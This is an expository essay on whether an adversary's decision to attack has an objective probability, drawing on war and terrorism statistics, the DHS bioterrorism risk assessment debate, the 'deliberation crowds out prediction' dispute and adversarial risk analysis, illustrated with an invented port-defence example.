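White (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, gives the example of US presidential assassinations. The United States had 44 presidents in 224 years, and assassins killed four of them, or 9 percent. Between 1865 and 1901 they killed three out of ten, or 30 percent. Since 1901 they have killed one, which White puts at 5 percent. An analyst in 1864 who relied on the record would have expected no assassinations in the next 40 years, but Lincoln was shot the following year. An analyst in 1902 who looked back over 40 years would have expected five in the twentieth century, but there was only one more, Kennedy's.

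Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. White sorted the presidents only by date, but an analyst could also sort them by how they travelled or how many guards they had. Each extra detail makes the class more like the case at hand but also smaller, until it contains only the current president.

Even the pattern of events over time can depend on the reference class. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) examined the gaps between successive conflicts. Between the same two states, the gaps generally followed a *power law*, in which the frequency of a gap falls in proportion to a fixed power of its length, which implies that a new conflict becomes less likely the longer peace has lasted. For conflicts anywhere in the world, the gaps looked more like those from a Poisson process, in which the time since the last conflict makes no difference. So a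 forecaster estimating whether two old enemies will fight next year has reason to consider how long they have been at peace if she uses the first class, but less reason if she uses the second.

The port's analyst had the same problem with earthquakes when she decided which ports were comparable. The problem does not arise for radium, because physicists know of no fact about an individual atom that would change its chance of decaying, so they can estimate that chance from any sample of the same isotope. For a decision, further facts, such as the group's funds or its leader's health, keep changing the probability. The analyst therefore has to judge which past decisions are exchangeable with the next one, and two competent analysts may judge differently.

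### An agent that changes its policy

Woo (2005), in *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA*, describes how quickly a record of past attacks can go out of date. After terrorists bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998, the United States fortified scores of embassies and moved others to safer sites. In November 2003, terrorists scouted the American mission in Istanbul, which had moved to a stronghold, but bombed the British consulate and the local headquarters of the bank HSBC instead. The frequency of attacks on American embassies in the 1990s would have been a poor guide to this change in targets.

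But a probability can change and still be objective. A worn pump is more likely to fail than a new one, and its failure still has an objective probability. The premise shows only that old frequencies can mislead an analyst about the present. This is a bigger problem with armed groups than with pumps, because wear follows patterns that engineers can study, while a group can suddenly reverse its policy for reasons that no outsider knows.

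The argument as a whole supports its conclusion that no frequency the analyst can calculate is *the* probability of the attack. But that conclusion is nearly as true of an earthquake next year, and it leaves open whether the decision has a physical chance for which frequencies are imperfect evidence.

### Does disagreement make probability subjective?

Singpurwalla (2020), in *"Adversarial Stress Testing" of Lifetime Distributions*, bases his argument for the subjective reading on his definition of adversaries as people whose expected utilities differ because they assign different probabilities, value the outcomes differently, or both. He takes it as axiomatic that people can have different probabilities only if probability is subjective. He concludes that neither the frequency reading nor the propensity reading "will be meaningful for every adversarial scenario", which would still allow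 them to be meaningful in some.

The axiom is also doubtful. Disagreement about a mountain's height doesn't make the height subjective. Suppose the port's analyst thinks a bomb's fuse will fail with probability 0.5, the attacker thinks 0.1, and that type of fuse has failed in 20 percent of a long series of tests. Their numbers are degrees of belief, as Singpurwalla says, but the test frequency is still meaningful, and both would benefit from knowing it. By his own definition, adversaries can agree on every probability and differ only in what they want.

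In Singpurwalla's worked case, a manufacturer states a probability that a product will last for a required time, and a consumer or regulator challenges it by betting. If the manufacturer is 90 percent sure that a pump will last a year, a ticket that pays \$10 if the pump fails should be worth \$1 to the manufacturer. If the regulator buys one at that price and the pump fails, she gets back ten times her stake, and Singpurwalla treats a larger multiple as stronger evidence against the manufacturer's probability. This is a neat way to test somebody's conviction about a one-off item, but it isn't about an attacker's choice either, because the pump doesn't choose whether to fail. Singpurwalla leaves conflicts between opponents who want to destroy each other to game theory.

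### Regularity in the outbreak of wars

The best evidence for objective probabilities comes from large numbers of decisions considered together. In *The Distribution of Wars in Time*, Richardson (1944) used a list compiled by Quincy Wright to count 299 outbreaks of war from 1500 to 1931, or about 0.69 a year, and compared them with a Poisson process of the same rate.

| Wars that began in the year | Number of years observed | Number expected |
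|---|---|---|
| 0 | 223 | 216.2 |
| 1 | 142 | 149.7 |
| 2 | 48 | 51.8 |
| 3 | 15 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.1 |
| More than 4 | 0 | 0.3 |

If the Poisson model were true, chance would produce a mismatch at least this large about 30 percent of the time. Richardson suggested that every year has the same large number of occasions for war, each with the same small probability of leading to one. He knew that this clashed with the popular habit of blaming a war on one or two named people. He compared war to marriage, where a biographer can explain why two particular people married even though marriage statistics are impersonal.

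The agreement disappears over longer periods. When Richardson divided the same years into eight blocks of 54, the number of outbreaks ranged from 16 (in 1716–1769) to 54 (in 1824–1877). Under a constant rate, the variance of these counts should be about equal to their mean. It was 3.6 times the mean, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries. So the rate of war varied between generations, though this didn't show in the yearly counts. Richardson also had to decide what to count as one war, and he entered the First World War as five.

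Richardson wasn't sure what a probability of war meant. He doubted that historians could imagine an infinite collection of wars from which the real ones were a random sample, or that historians could have degrees of belief that obeyed quantitative rules. "Personally, I have difficulties both ways," he wrote, and he hoped for some new foundation.

In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) repeated the analysis with modern methods, using the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 that killed at least 1,000 people in battle. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between wars were consistent with a Poisson process. The number of deaths in the larger wars followed a power law. If both patterns continue unchanged, the probability of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War in the next hundred years is about 43 percent.

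Researchers disagree about whether the patterns have stayed the same. Only five wars that began between 1940 and 2003 killed more than about 26,600 people in battle, compared with 19 between 1823 and 1939. Clauset found that an unchanging process would produce a peace at least this long and quiet 62 percent of the time. But *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) modelled all the war sizes instead of only the largest and found evidence of a change, most likely in 1950. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) found changes around 1910 and 1950, and also around the 1830s and 1994. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) reanalyses the same 95 wars alongside the frequency of certain words in books, on the strong assumption that the two series share one turning point.

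Clauset found that the data are compatible with a constant rate, which is weaker than showing that the rate is constant. He acknowledges that a test on 95 wars has little power. By his calculation, the post-war pattern would have to last about another century before anyone could distinguish it from luck. The 43 percent figure therefore depends on the assumption that the rate has stayed constant since 1945, which the record can neither establish nor rule out.

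### From many decisions to one

Even a perfectly steady rate of war wouldn't show that each decision to go to war is a matter of chance. *Predictions of War Duration* (2025) fits a simple random model to how long wars lasted and concludes too quickly that all attempts to predict their length will fail, on the grounds that random events can't be predicted. Suppose everybody in a large city books a holiday months ahead. The number who leave in a given minute could still follow the Poisson formula closely, although each person knows when they are leaving. Many unrelated schedules can add up to this pattern whether or not any single schedule involves chance.

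An aggregate pattern can also be of little use for forecasting one case. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) studied how the number of battle deaths changes from one year of a war to the next. In civil wars since 1946, a tenfold rise was about as common as a tenfold fall. A model that repeatedly multiplies the death toll by random factors of this kind reproduces the spread of civil war sizes. But when the researchers applied it to wars still going on in 2008, the uncertainty about the wars' final sizes was enormous.

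White thinks that much of the quarrel between statisticians and terrorism scholars comes from confusing these two levels. He quotes Sherlock Holmes, who said that an individual is an insoluble puzzle but that people in the aggregate become "a mathematical certainty". The scholars want to know what particular people will do, and White thinks statisticians should admit that their methods often can't predict this.

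### The probability of an attack as large as September 11

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked how likely it was that at least one terrorist attack between 1968 and 2007 would be as deadly as the one on New York on September 11, 2001, which they counted as killing 2,749 people. Their data covered 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide. They first removed the New York attack so that it couldn't influence the estimate of its own probability. The largest remaining attack, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, killed about 500 people.

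They then drew a random sample from the recorded attacks, with replacement, so that some attacks appeared several times and others not at all. They fitted a curve to the more severe attacks in the sample, usually those that killed at least ten people, and used it to calculate the probability of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results. With a power-law curve, each attack has a probability of about 0.000027 of being that deadly, so the probability of at least one among 13,274 is

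$$1 - (1 - 0.000027)^{13{,}274} \approx 0.30.$$

They tried three types of curve, because statistical tests couldn't tell which was right.

| Curve fitted to the severe attacks | Estimated probability, 1968–2007 | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 11% | 6.3–17.2% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 11.5–27.2% |
| Power law, starting at ten deaths | 30% | 20.3–40.5% |
| Power law, starting point also estimated | 35% | 18.2–66.9% |

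Clauset and Woodard's result, 11–35 percent, is the range of the four estimates. A margin of error would be wider. The curves fit the data similarly well but diverge between 500 and 2,749 deaths, where there are no data. All four estimates support Clauset and Woodard's conclusion that an attack of that size was not a statistical outlier.

The reference class problem comes up again here. When they used only international attacks, which made up 12 percent of the records, the estimated probability of at least one such catastrophe was 47.5 percent. That is higher than any of the four estimates for all attacks. Since all attacks include the international ones, no one could coherently believe both numbers. The intervals overlap, so the mismatch may be due to sparse data, but an analyst who wants one number still has to decide how to group the attacks.

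The method also treats the severities of attacks as independent draws from one unchanging distribution. *Editorial* (Paddock, 2013) reports that the statisticians invited to discuss the paper questioned whether terrorist events are independent and identically distributed. Clauset and Woodard agreed that it would be foolish to believe this in a strong sense, but thought the assumption reasonable for the whole world over several decades.

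### What a base rate can and cannot support

An estimate like this gives an analyst a *base rate*, a starting probability drawn from a broad class of cases. If someone claims that another attack of this size is practically impossible, or certain within a year, the record is a good reason to doubt the claim. White warns that the choice of period affects how alarming the figure sounds. A probability of 11–35 percent over 40 years is equivalent to roughly 1 in 100,000 a day.

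An insurer can also use the figure to set a premium. Suppose a worldwide insurance pool would pay out \$40 billion after an attack of this size. A probability of 11 percent over 40 years corresponds to a rate of about 0.003 a year, and 35 percent to about 0.011. The pool would need roughly \$117 million to \$431 million a year to cover the expected loss, before expenses and a margin for higher losses than expected. The insurer doesn't need to know who will attack or why, as long as the pool covers the whole world and the rate remains accurate. But an insurer can't use the figure to price cover for one building in New York, because Clauset and Woodard's method doesn't estimate where an attack will happen.

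Forecasts also depend on how many attacks people decide to carry out. For 2012–2021, Clauset and Woodard estimated a 19–46 percent probability of another attack as deadly as September 11 if there were about 2,000 deadly attacks a year. Their estimate was 4–12 percent for 400 attacks a year and 64–94 percent for 10,000. They chose these three scenarios rather than deriving them from a model of what attackers want.

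The analyst can't estimate the effect of a new defence from the base rate. Clauset and Woodard note that the record contains only attacks that happened, so their estimates are conditional on past efforts at prevention. Suppose that ports like hers, none of which had a barrier, suffered 8 attacks in 400 port-years, or 2 percent a year. A barrier might deter half the attackers, deter none, or send them all to the ferry terminal. The 8 attacks are consistent with all three possibilities, so she needs other evidence to choose between them.

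Historical data can provide that evidence if other defenders have already tried something similar. White cites studies that estimated how past interventions affected aircraft hijackings and terrorist violence in Northern Ireland. If some ports had built barriers and others hadn't, the analyst could compare them, but she would have to allow for the possibility that port operators built barriers where they expected attacks. If nobody has tried the defence, she needs a model of how the attacker decides.

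### Choosing by a random device

A decision most clearly has an objective probability when the agent lets a chance device make it. Suppose a guard commander has three terminals to patrol and one team. She rolls a die and sends the team to the first terminal on a 1, 2 or 3, to the second on a 4 or 5, and to the third on a 6. If the die is fair, the chances are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Lewis's Principal Principle implies that anyone, including an attacker, who knows the procedure and hasn't seen the roll should adopt those numbers as degrees of belief.

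The objections to objective probability are much weaker here. The commander makes tonight's choice only once, but the die gives that single choice an objective probability. The obvious reference class is the nights on which she uses the same die and rule. An attacker who watches for months can learn the proportions accurately and still not know where the team will be tonight.

Los Angeles International Airport put this idea into practice in 2007, when its police began using ARMOR, a program developed by computer scientists at the University of Southern California, to decide where to set up vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and when to send dog patrols through the terminals. The program assigns a probability to each possible schedule, giving more weight to more valuable targets, and then draws a schedule at random according to those probabilities. Game theorists call this a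 mixed strategy. It is meant to avoid the patterns that people tend to fall into when they make schedules themselves, which an attacker could exploit.

The objective probability in such a decision covers only the random draw. The police chose to use the program and supplied the values of the targets, and neither choice was random. Officers can also override a schedule. If the commander with the die follows it only 90 percent of the time and otherwise sends the team to the first terminal, the probability for that terminal is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1, or 0.55. This figure combines the die's probability of 0.5 with an estimate, 0.9, of how often she follows it.

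Computers also usually generate "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value called a seed, so someone who knew the seed and the program could predict the draw. For everyone else the draw is as unpredictable as a die roll, but a strict believer in physical chance would want the seed to come from something like radioactive decay.

### Does an undeliberated choice have a physical chance?

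Most attackers don't decide by rolling dice. If the leaders of the armed group haven't yet thought about the port, is there already a physical chance that they will decide to attack it this year?

One answer is yes, because people are physical systems. If the laws of nature leave the future open and assign a chance to each possible outcome, they also assign a chance to the leaders choosing to attack. That chance may be impossible to calculate, but so are the chances of many complicated physical events. It would change as the leaders received news and argued with each other, and it would reach 0 or 1 by the time they had acted.

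This answer works only if the laws of nature are indeterministic in a way that affects the decision. If the present state of the world settles what the leaders will do, the chance is 0 or 1 today and the analyst doesn't know which. Some philosophers allow intermediate chances even in a deterministic world, because a theory that gives a tossed coin a chance of one half may be the best summary of how coins land. The probabilities in a science of human choice could perhaps count as chances for the same reason. Lewis himself rejected chances between 0 and 1 in a deterministic world.

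The other answer is that it isn't clear what an objective probability of such a decision would mean. Physicists can give the probability that a radium atom will decay because they have a well-tested theory and vast numbers of identical atoms. No comparable theory gives the probability, based on an armed group's current state, that it will make a decision it hasn't yet considered. No one could check the number either, because the leaders will never be in exactly this state again. On this view, the leaders' aims, habits and resources make an attack more or less plausible, but nothing about the leaders makes 0.013 a more correct probability than 0.02.

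The argument that a decision has an objective chance is coherent, but it depends on unsettled questions about physics and about what chances are. It also gives the analyst no way to find the chance's value. If she believes the chance exists, she has to average over its possible values, as the engineer did for the pump. A colleague who thinks the decision has no objective chance can reach the same number from the same evidence, and expected utility calculations would then support the same recommendation about the barrier. The two would still disagree about whether that number could be wrong before anyone knows what the group has decided.

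## From whose point of view is the model drawn?

The port director has to decide whether to build a barrier at the main quay. The port's insurer wants to know how likely she is to build it, because the barrier affects how much he should expect to pay out. In his model, her choice is therefore an uncertain event. In her own model it is a decision, and she wants to know what will happen if she builds the barrier and what will happen if she doesn't, so she doesn't need the insurer's probability.

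Analysts show the difference with two kinds of node in a tree. At a *chance node*, every branch has a probability. At a *decision node*, somebody takes whichever branch has the highest expected utility for them, so the branches need no probabilities. An analyst can draw the defender's choices as either kind of node, and the attacker's too, which gives four possible models of one conflict. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) set out all four in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*.

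### One attack, four models

Suppose the authority has reliable intelligence that an armed group will attack either the main quay or the ferry terminal this year. As before, an attack would do 100 units of damage at the quay, or 20 with a barrier, and 90 at the terminal. The group wants to do as much damage as it can.

The insurer treats both sides' choices as chance events. He thinks the barrier will be built with probability 0.6, and that the group will attack the quay with probability 0.7 if there is no barrier and 0.3 if there is one. Expected damage is then 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 90 = 97 without the barrier and 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 90 = 69 with it. His overall expected damage is 0.4 × 97 + 0.6 × 69, or about 80. This model suits someone who bears the loss but controls neither side's choices.

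The director can use the insurer's probabilities for the group, but she treats the barrier as her own decision. She compares 97 with 69 and finds the barrier is worth up to 28 units to her. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios, Rios Insua and Banks, 2009) recommends this one-sided design, which advises one party using probabilities for how the others will behave. The advice is only as reliable as the probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, which she might estimate by solving the group's decision problem while treating its aims as uncertain.

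A planner who plays the part of the group does the reverse. Suppose the group has to order its equipment before it can find out whether there will be a barrier. If it gives the barrier a probability of 0.6, it expects to do 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 52 units of damage at the quay and 90 at the ferry terminal, so it chooses the terminal. It would choose the quay only if it thought the barrier less than 12.5 percent likely. The planner is working out what a group with these aims and beliefs would do, so the 0.6 has to be the group's own probability. Even if the director has secretly decided to build nothing, the group will still choose the terminal.

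In the last model both sides decide, and the group sees the port's defences before it acts. It attacks the quay and does 100 units of damage if there is no barrier, and attacks the terminal and does 90 if there is one. So if each side chooses well and the director knows what the group wants, the barrier reduces the damage by only 10 units.

The difference between 28 and 10 can reverse the advice. At a cost of 15 units, the director should build the barrier if her probabilities for the group are sound, but not if the group is certain to look first and pick the more damaging target.

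### A bioterrorism assessment without decisions

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had to choose between such models when a 2004 presidential directive required it to assess the threat from biological weapons. DHS completed its first assessment on January 31, 2006, according to the National Research Council, which it asked to review the work. The council's committee criticized the assessment in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008).

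One chapter of that review, the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, explains how the assessment ranked 28 pathogens by the deaths expected from terrorists using them. The analysts built an event tree with 17 stages, beginning with how often a group tries to attack and including its choice of target and pathogen. Twelve stages represented the attacker's choices and five represented American attempts to stop or detect the attack. The analysts modelled all 17, including the attacker's choices, as chance nodes. Experts supplied the probabilities, with ranges to show their uncertainty. The full tree had about a billion possible paths, so the analysts ran a separate tree for each pathogen. The smallest had 1,184 scenarios and the largest had 192,928.

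This is the insurer's kind of model, and its results were also the kind an insurer would use, but the department then divided each one by the total so that the 28 risks added up to 1. The committee pointed out that a ranking on this scale can't guide spending. If a new alarm system cut expected deaths from every pathogen by two-thirds, no figure in the ranking would change. The department objected that the committee was criticizing the scope of the assessment, which the White House had set.

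The committee's main complaint was that the department had used the probabilities of an adversary's choices as inputs, when for decisions this complex they should be outputs of an analysis. Suppose scientists discover that one pathogen is much deadlier than anybody thought. A group that wants to kill people now has a stronger reason to choose it. In the 2006 tree, the estimated deaths from such an attack would go up, but the probability of the group choosing that pathogen would stay where the experts had put it. To give a good probability for one stage, an expert would need to think through the attacker's whole plan, and the committee saw no evidence that the experts had done so.

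The National Academies proposed turning each of the attacker's chance nodes into a decision node, at which the attacker picks the branch with the greatest expected damage. American actions would remain chance nodes, because the attacker can't be sure of them. They called this "a model from the terrorist's point of view". They also proposed a defender-attacker-defender model, in which both sides make decisions and the attacker sees the government's defences before choosing.

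Five members of the committee added a weaker argument in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argued that experts using the 2006 method before September 11 would have given small probabilities to al-Qa'ida choosing the World Trade Center and to its using planes, and that multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. But any attack is improbable if you describe it in that much detail, and an event tree adds up the risks from all the attacks in it. A thousand different scenarios, each with a probability of one in ten thousand, give a one-in-ten chance that one of them happens.

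### The defence of expert probabilities

DHS (2008), replying to a draft of the review, said that the intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' aims and decision processes before giving their probabilities, and so had already taken an intelligent adversary into account. It also recalled that committee member Stephen Pollock had said at a 2007 meeting that an analyst could well combine all this in a single probability. The draft's claim that the assessment "does not consider intelligent adversaries" was weakened in the published version to "does not properly model" them.

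The department also criticized the committee's alternative, a model in which terrorists choose the most damaging attack, because it assumes that they know which attack that is. The US government had spent a decade developing models of the consequences of attacks and still couldn't always predict them accurately. The department argued that an analyst should use the consequences that the terrorists expect, but that nobody had the data to do this.

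The port example shows why this objection matters. Suppose the group wrongly believes that the barrier is useless. It will attack the quay, expecting to do 100 units of damage, but will do only 20. An analyst who assumes the group knows what the port's engineers know will predict an attack on the ferry terminal and 90 units of damage.

The committee had already responded to some of this criticism, saying that it wasn't asking for predictions of what terrorists would do and that its approach would produce a conservative estimate of the risk. That is a good reason to use the method to find out how bad an attack could be, but a weaker reason to use it to choose a defence, because overestimating the damage under some options more than others can lead to the wrong choice. When the barrier costs 15 units, the director's best choice in the model with decisions on both sides is not to build it. But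 if the group doesn't believe in the barrier, building it would reduce her total loss from 100 to 35.

DHS commissioned Barry Ezell, a US Army analyst, and Detlof von Winterfeldt, a decision analyst at the University of Southern California, to ask seven specialists about the dispute. In a letter attached to DHS's reply, they reported that five of the seven agreed that PRA and event trees are useful for analysing terrorism. The other two, Vicki Bier and Yacov Haimes, had reservations about using only these methods, but wanted to supplement them rather than replace them. The seven answered about PRA in general, since some of them may not have known the 2006 assessment. The poll is therefore good evidence that specialists disagreed with rejecting the method outright, but provides little evidence about the quality of DHS's probabilities.

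Ezell and von Winterfeldt recommended assigning attack probabilities based on current defences and reassessing them whenever the defences change. They thought conditioning a probability in this way was no different in principle for attackers than for natural hazards.

Both methods rely on expert judgement, because experts also have to supply most of the committee's model's inputs about what the attacker wants, believes and is able to do. The model's advantage is that a new finding about a pathogen automatically changes the predicted choice. With direct probabilities, somebody has to notice that the finding matters and ask the experts again, which is easy to forget when the tree contains thousands of probabilities. The model's disadvantage is that it can miss things the experts know but cannot explain. For example, they may know that a group favours certain weapons without being able to say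 why. They can express this in a direct probability, but a model in which the group is assumed to maximize damage will miss it.

DHS said it would adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later assessments. In 2011, Brown, who had served on the committee, and Cox still argued that applying traditional PRA to terrorism was unjustified in general.

### Can the director predict her own choice?

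The director ignored the insurer's 0.6 because she had no use for it. Some philosophers hold that she couldn't have adopted it even if she had wanted to. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that a person who is still deciding what to do can't assign probabilities to her own options, a view known by the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

One of their arguments is about betting. On Ramsey and de Finetti's account of belief, the director should have one price, as a fraction of the prize, for a ticket that pays out if she builds the barrier. Suppose she would pay up to \$5 to avoid building it. If somebody offers her a ticket for 50 cents that pays \$1 if she builds, she declines, because building would gain her 50 cents but lose her something worth \$5. If the ticket is \$50 and pays \$100, she buys it and builds the barrier, which leaves her \$45 better off.

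The price was half the prize both times. Her answer depended on whether the net gain was more than \$5, not on the odds. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?*, describes this as the core of the betting argument. If degrees of belief are betting prices, and no price captures her attitude to building, then she has no degree of belief about it.

Spohn and Levi also argued that such a probability would be useless in making the choice. The barrier reduces expected damage from 97 to 69 whether she thinks she is 10 percent or 90 percent likely to build it.

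A further worry, about freedom, counts only against probabilities of 0 and 1. If the director is already certain that she will build, it is hard to see how she could still choose not to. Rabinowicz distinguishes a ban on these extreme probabilities from the stronger thesis that she has no probabilities for her options at all. Levi stood by the slogan in his reply, *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, although he thought that even the weaker thesis was false as Rabinowicz had worded it.

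The philosopher James Joyce answered the betting argument by saying that bets are a poor way to measure beliefs about one's own acts. A bet on her own act gives the director a new reason to perform it. Her willingness to buy the ticket shows what she would do once she had it, but not how strongly she expected to build before the offer. The bet on sleeping well has a similar problem, and nobody concludes that the bettor has no opinion about how he will sleep. Joyce accepts that beliefs about one's own acts play no part in justifying those acts, but he thinks people need such beliefs to be free agents. Rabinowicz also found the case for the strong thesis unconvincing.

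Hájek went further in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), where he rejected many of the main arguments for the thesis and suggested several uses for probabilities of one's own options. The director could use such a probability if her finance office asked, while she was still deciding, how much damage to expect this year. Without a probability for building, she can say only that the figure is between 69 and 97. If she thinks she is 60 percent likely to build, she can give the insurer's answer of about 80.

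The two sides may partly mean different things by "degree of belief". Yang Liu and Huw Price, in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018), argue that disagreements about the slogan are often about terminology. They think the slogan holds if degrees of belief are defined through choices and bets, as Ramsey did, but that the definition can trivially be extended so that the slogan fails. The dispute has limited importance for a risk model, because the director can leave the probability out of her decision either way. Even its defenders don't claim that she needs it to compare the two options.

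The thesis also concerns only the person who is deciding. It gives the insurer no reason to withdraw his 0.6 and the director no reason to avoid probabilities for what the group will do. Askell, in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), considers a different claim, that nobody, including an observer, can always predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about the agent and the situation, and even if the agent doesn't choose at random. But an insurer who can't be certain what the director will do can still think she is more likely than not to build.

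### Choices she will make later

The director may also have to act after an attack has begun, as in the defender-attacker-defender model that Rios and colleagues discuss. Analysts usually solve such a model backwards. They assume that the director will choose the best option at her last move, and use the value of that option to work out what she should do at her first.

For example, suppose the director is sure that the group will attack the ferry terminal. An evacuation system there costs 20 units and cuts the damage from 90 to 30, provided that she orders an evacuation as soon as the alarm sounds. If the model treats the order as a decision, she will give it, so the system prevents 60 units of damage at a cost of 20 and she should buy it.

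But she may doubt that she will give the order in time, because she waited for confirmation during each past false alarm. If she thinks there is only a 30 percent chance that she will, the system saves 0.3 × 60 = 18 units on average, which is less than the 20 it costs. She should buy it only if the chance is above one in three. If an automatic trigger costs another 10 units and always works, the system and trigger together save 60 units for 30, so she should buy both.

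From her point of view today, her later order therefore belongs at a chance node, much like someone else's choice. It may even be someone else's choice, since she could have left the job by then. The betting argument is also weaker here. She can't guarantee that she will win a bet on next year's order by deciding now, because she may change her mind when the alarm sounds.

The committee's model with decisions on both sides excludes this kind of doubt by assuming that the government will fully carry out its best response after an attack, for example by distributing its stockpiled vaccine. A government that doubts whether its successors could do this quickly should value the stockpile less, or spend some of the money on making distribution more reliable.

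Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* describes a broader version of the slogan, on which someone deciding what to do should ignore evidence about what she is likely to do. The director would be wrong to apply this to the evacuation order while deciding whether to buy the system, because she needs to consider her record of waiting. Once the alarm sounds, she is deciding whether to give the order. Giving it will prevent 60 units of damage, and her record of waiting is no reason to wait again.

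## How is a probability for another agent's choice derived?

The port director can decide without a probability for her own choice, but she needs one for the attacker's choice. She could ask experts for it, as DHS did, or calculate it using *adversarial risk analysis* (ARA). In ARA, the director writes down the attacker's decision problem, puts probabilities on whatever she doesn't know about it, and works out how likely such an attacker is to choose each attack. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) compares this with asking for a raise. A sensible employee first thinks about what the boss values and how he will decide, and will probably be disappointed if she gets that wrong.

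### From the attacker's problem to a probability

Let $d$ stand for a defence, $a$ for an attack (one option is not to attack) and $s$ for the outcome. The expected utility of a defence is

$$\psi_D(d) = \sum_a p_D(a \mid d) \sum_s p_D(s \mid d, a)\, u_D(d, a, s),$$

and the defender should choose the $d$ that makes this largest. The subscript $D$ means that the utilities and probabilities are hers. Her utilities $u_D$ come from thinking about what she wants, and engineers can estimate $p_D(s \mid d,a)$, the probability of each outcome once both sides have chosen, with conventional risk analysis. Banks and colleagues say that the probability of the attacker's choice is usually the hardest part to get.

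To find it, she considers an attacker who sees the defence and then maximizes his own expected utility. He picks the $a$ with the largest $\sum_s p_A(s \mid d,a)\, u_A(d,a,s)$, where the subscript $A$ marks his own beliefs and values. If she knew these, she could predict his choice with certainty. Since she doesn't, she replaces them with random versions, $P_A$ and $U_A$, whose distributions describe her uncertainty about him. Her probability for an attack is then the probability that it comes out as his best option:

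$$p_D(a \mid d) = \Pr\Big[\,a \text{ maximizes } \sum_s P_A(s \mid d,a)\, U_A(d,a,s)\Big].$$

The defender's probability for the attacker's choice is a degree of belief, because it comes entirely from what she doesn't know about him. He need not be choosing at random, and may have no doubt about what he will do.

### Screening containers at the port

US Customs and Border Protection has installed radiation sensors to screen cargo containers because it worries that terrorists could smuggle in material for a dirty bomb or a nuclear device. Merrick and McLay note in *Is Screening Cargo Containers for Smuggled Nuclear Threats Worthwhile?* that some studies have questioned the value of improving this system. A small invented example shows why that value depends so much on the attacker.

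Suppose screening costs the port 60 units and cuts the probability that an attack succeeds from 0.8 to 0.3. A successful attack costs the port 100 units. If the director treats an attack as certain, she expects to lose 80 without screening and 60 + 0.3 × 100 = 90 with it. She shouldn't screen, because she would pay 60 units to prevent 50 units of expected damage.

Now suppose that the attacker can see whether the port screens, knows both success rates, and may give up. He values success at 1, not attacking at 0 and failure at $-k$, where $k$ measures how much he minds failing. The director thinks $k$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. Without screening, an attack is worth $0.8 - 0.2k$ to him, which is positive for every $k$ in that range, so he attacks. With screening, it is worth $0.3 - 0.7k$, which is positive only if $k$ is below 3/7, or about 0.43. This covers 21 percent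 of the range, so the probability of attack is 0.21. The expected loss with screening is 60 + 0.21 × 30, or about 66, and she should screen.

Finally, suppose that the attacker could instead attack a second site, where he succeeds with probability 0.5, and that success there is worth the same to him and causes the defender the same loss. If she doesn't screen at the port, he still prefers to attack it. If she does, attacking the second site is worth $0.5 - 0.5k$ to him, which is more than the port's $0.3 - 0.7k$ whatever $k$ is. He attacks the second site if $k$ is below 1, which has a probability of one half. Her expected loss if she screens is now 60 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 85, so she shouldn't screen after all.

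| Assumption about the attacker | Probability of an attack if the port screens | Expected loss with screening | Expected loss without screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| He attacks the port whatever happens | 1 | 90 | 80 |
| He may give up | 0.21 | about 66 | 80 |
| He may give up or switch to a second site | 0.50 | 85 | 80 |

The advice reverses twice, although the scanners and their cost never change. The last two rows use the same beliefs about $k$ and differ only in what the attacker can do. Listing his options correctly can therefore matter more than estimating his utilities precisely. Assuming the worst about the probability of attack leads the director to leave the port unscreened, so it isn't the cautious choice here.

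The model also shows how the probability of attack would change if the defence changed. If there is no second site and better scanners cut the success rate from 0.3 to 0.2, the attacker goes ahead only if $k$ is below 0.25, and the probability of attack falls from 0.21 to 0.125. Expected damage falls from 6.4 to 2.5.

### Simulating an attacker with unknown beliefs

The attacker's choice depends on how well he thinks the scanners work, and he may never have had a chance to test them. Suppose the director thinks that his own probability of getting past them, $p$, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, and that it has nothing to do with $k$. An attack is then worth $p - (1-p)k$ to him. With two unknowns she could still do the sum by hand, but real problems have many more, so analysts usually simulate. They draw a value for each unknown, work out what an attacker with those values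 would do, and repeat. Four draws might look like this:

| $k$ | $p$ | Value of attacking | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.22 | attack |
| 1.2 | 0.45 | −0.21 | don't attack |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | −0.04 | don't attack |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.065 | attack |

In 10,000 draws, the attacker attacks about 23.5 percent of the time, give or take about half a percentage point. That is her probability of attack, which gives her an expected loss of about 67 with screening. She uses his $p$ only to predict his choice. To calculate the damage, she uses her own engineers' estimate of 0.3.

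### When the attacker can't see the defence

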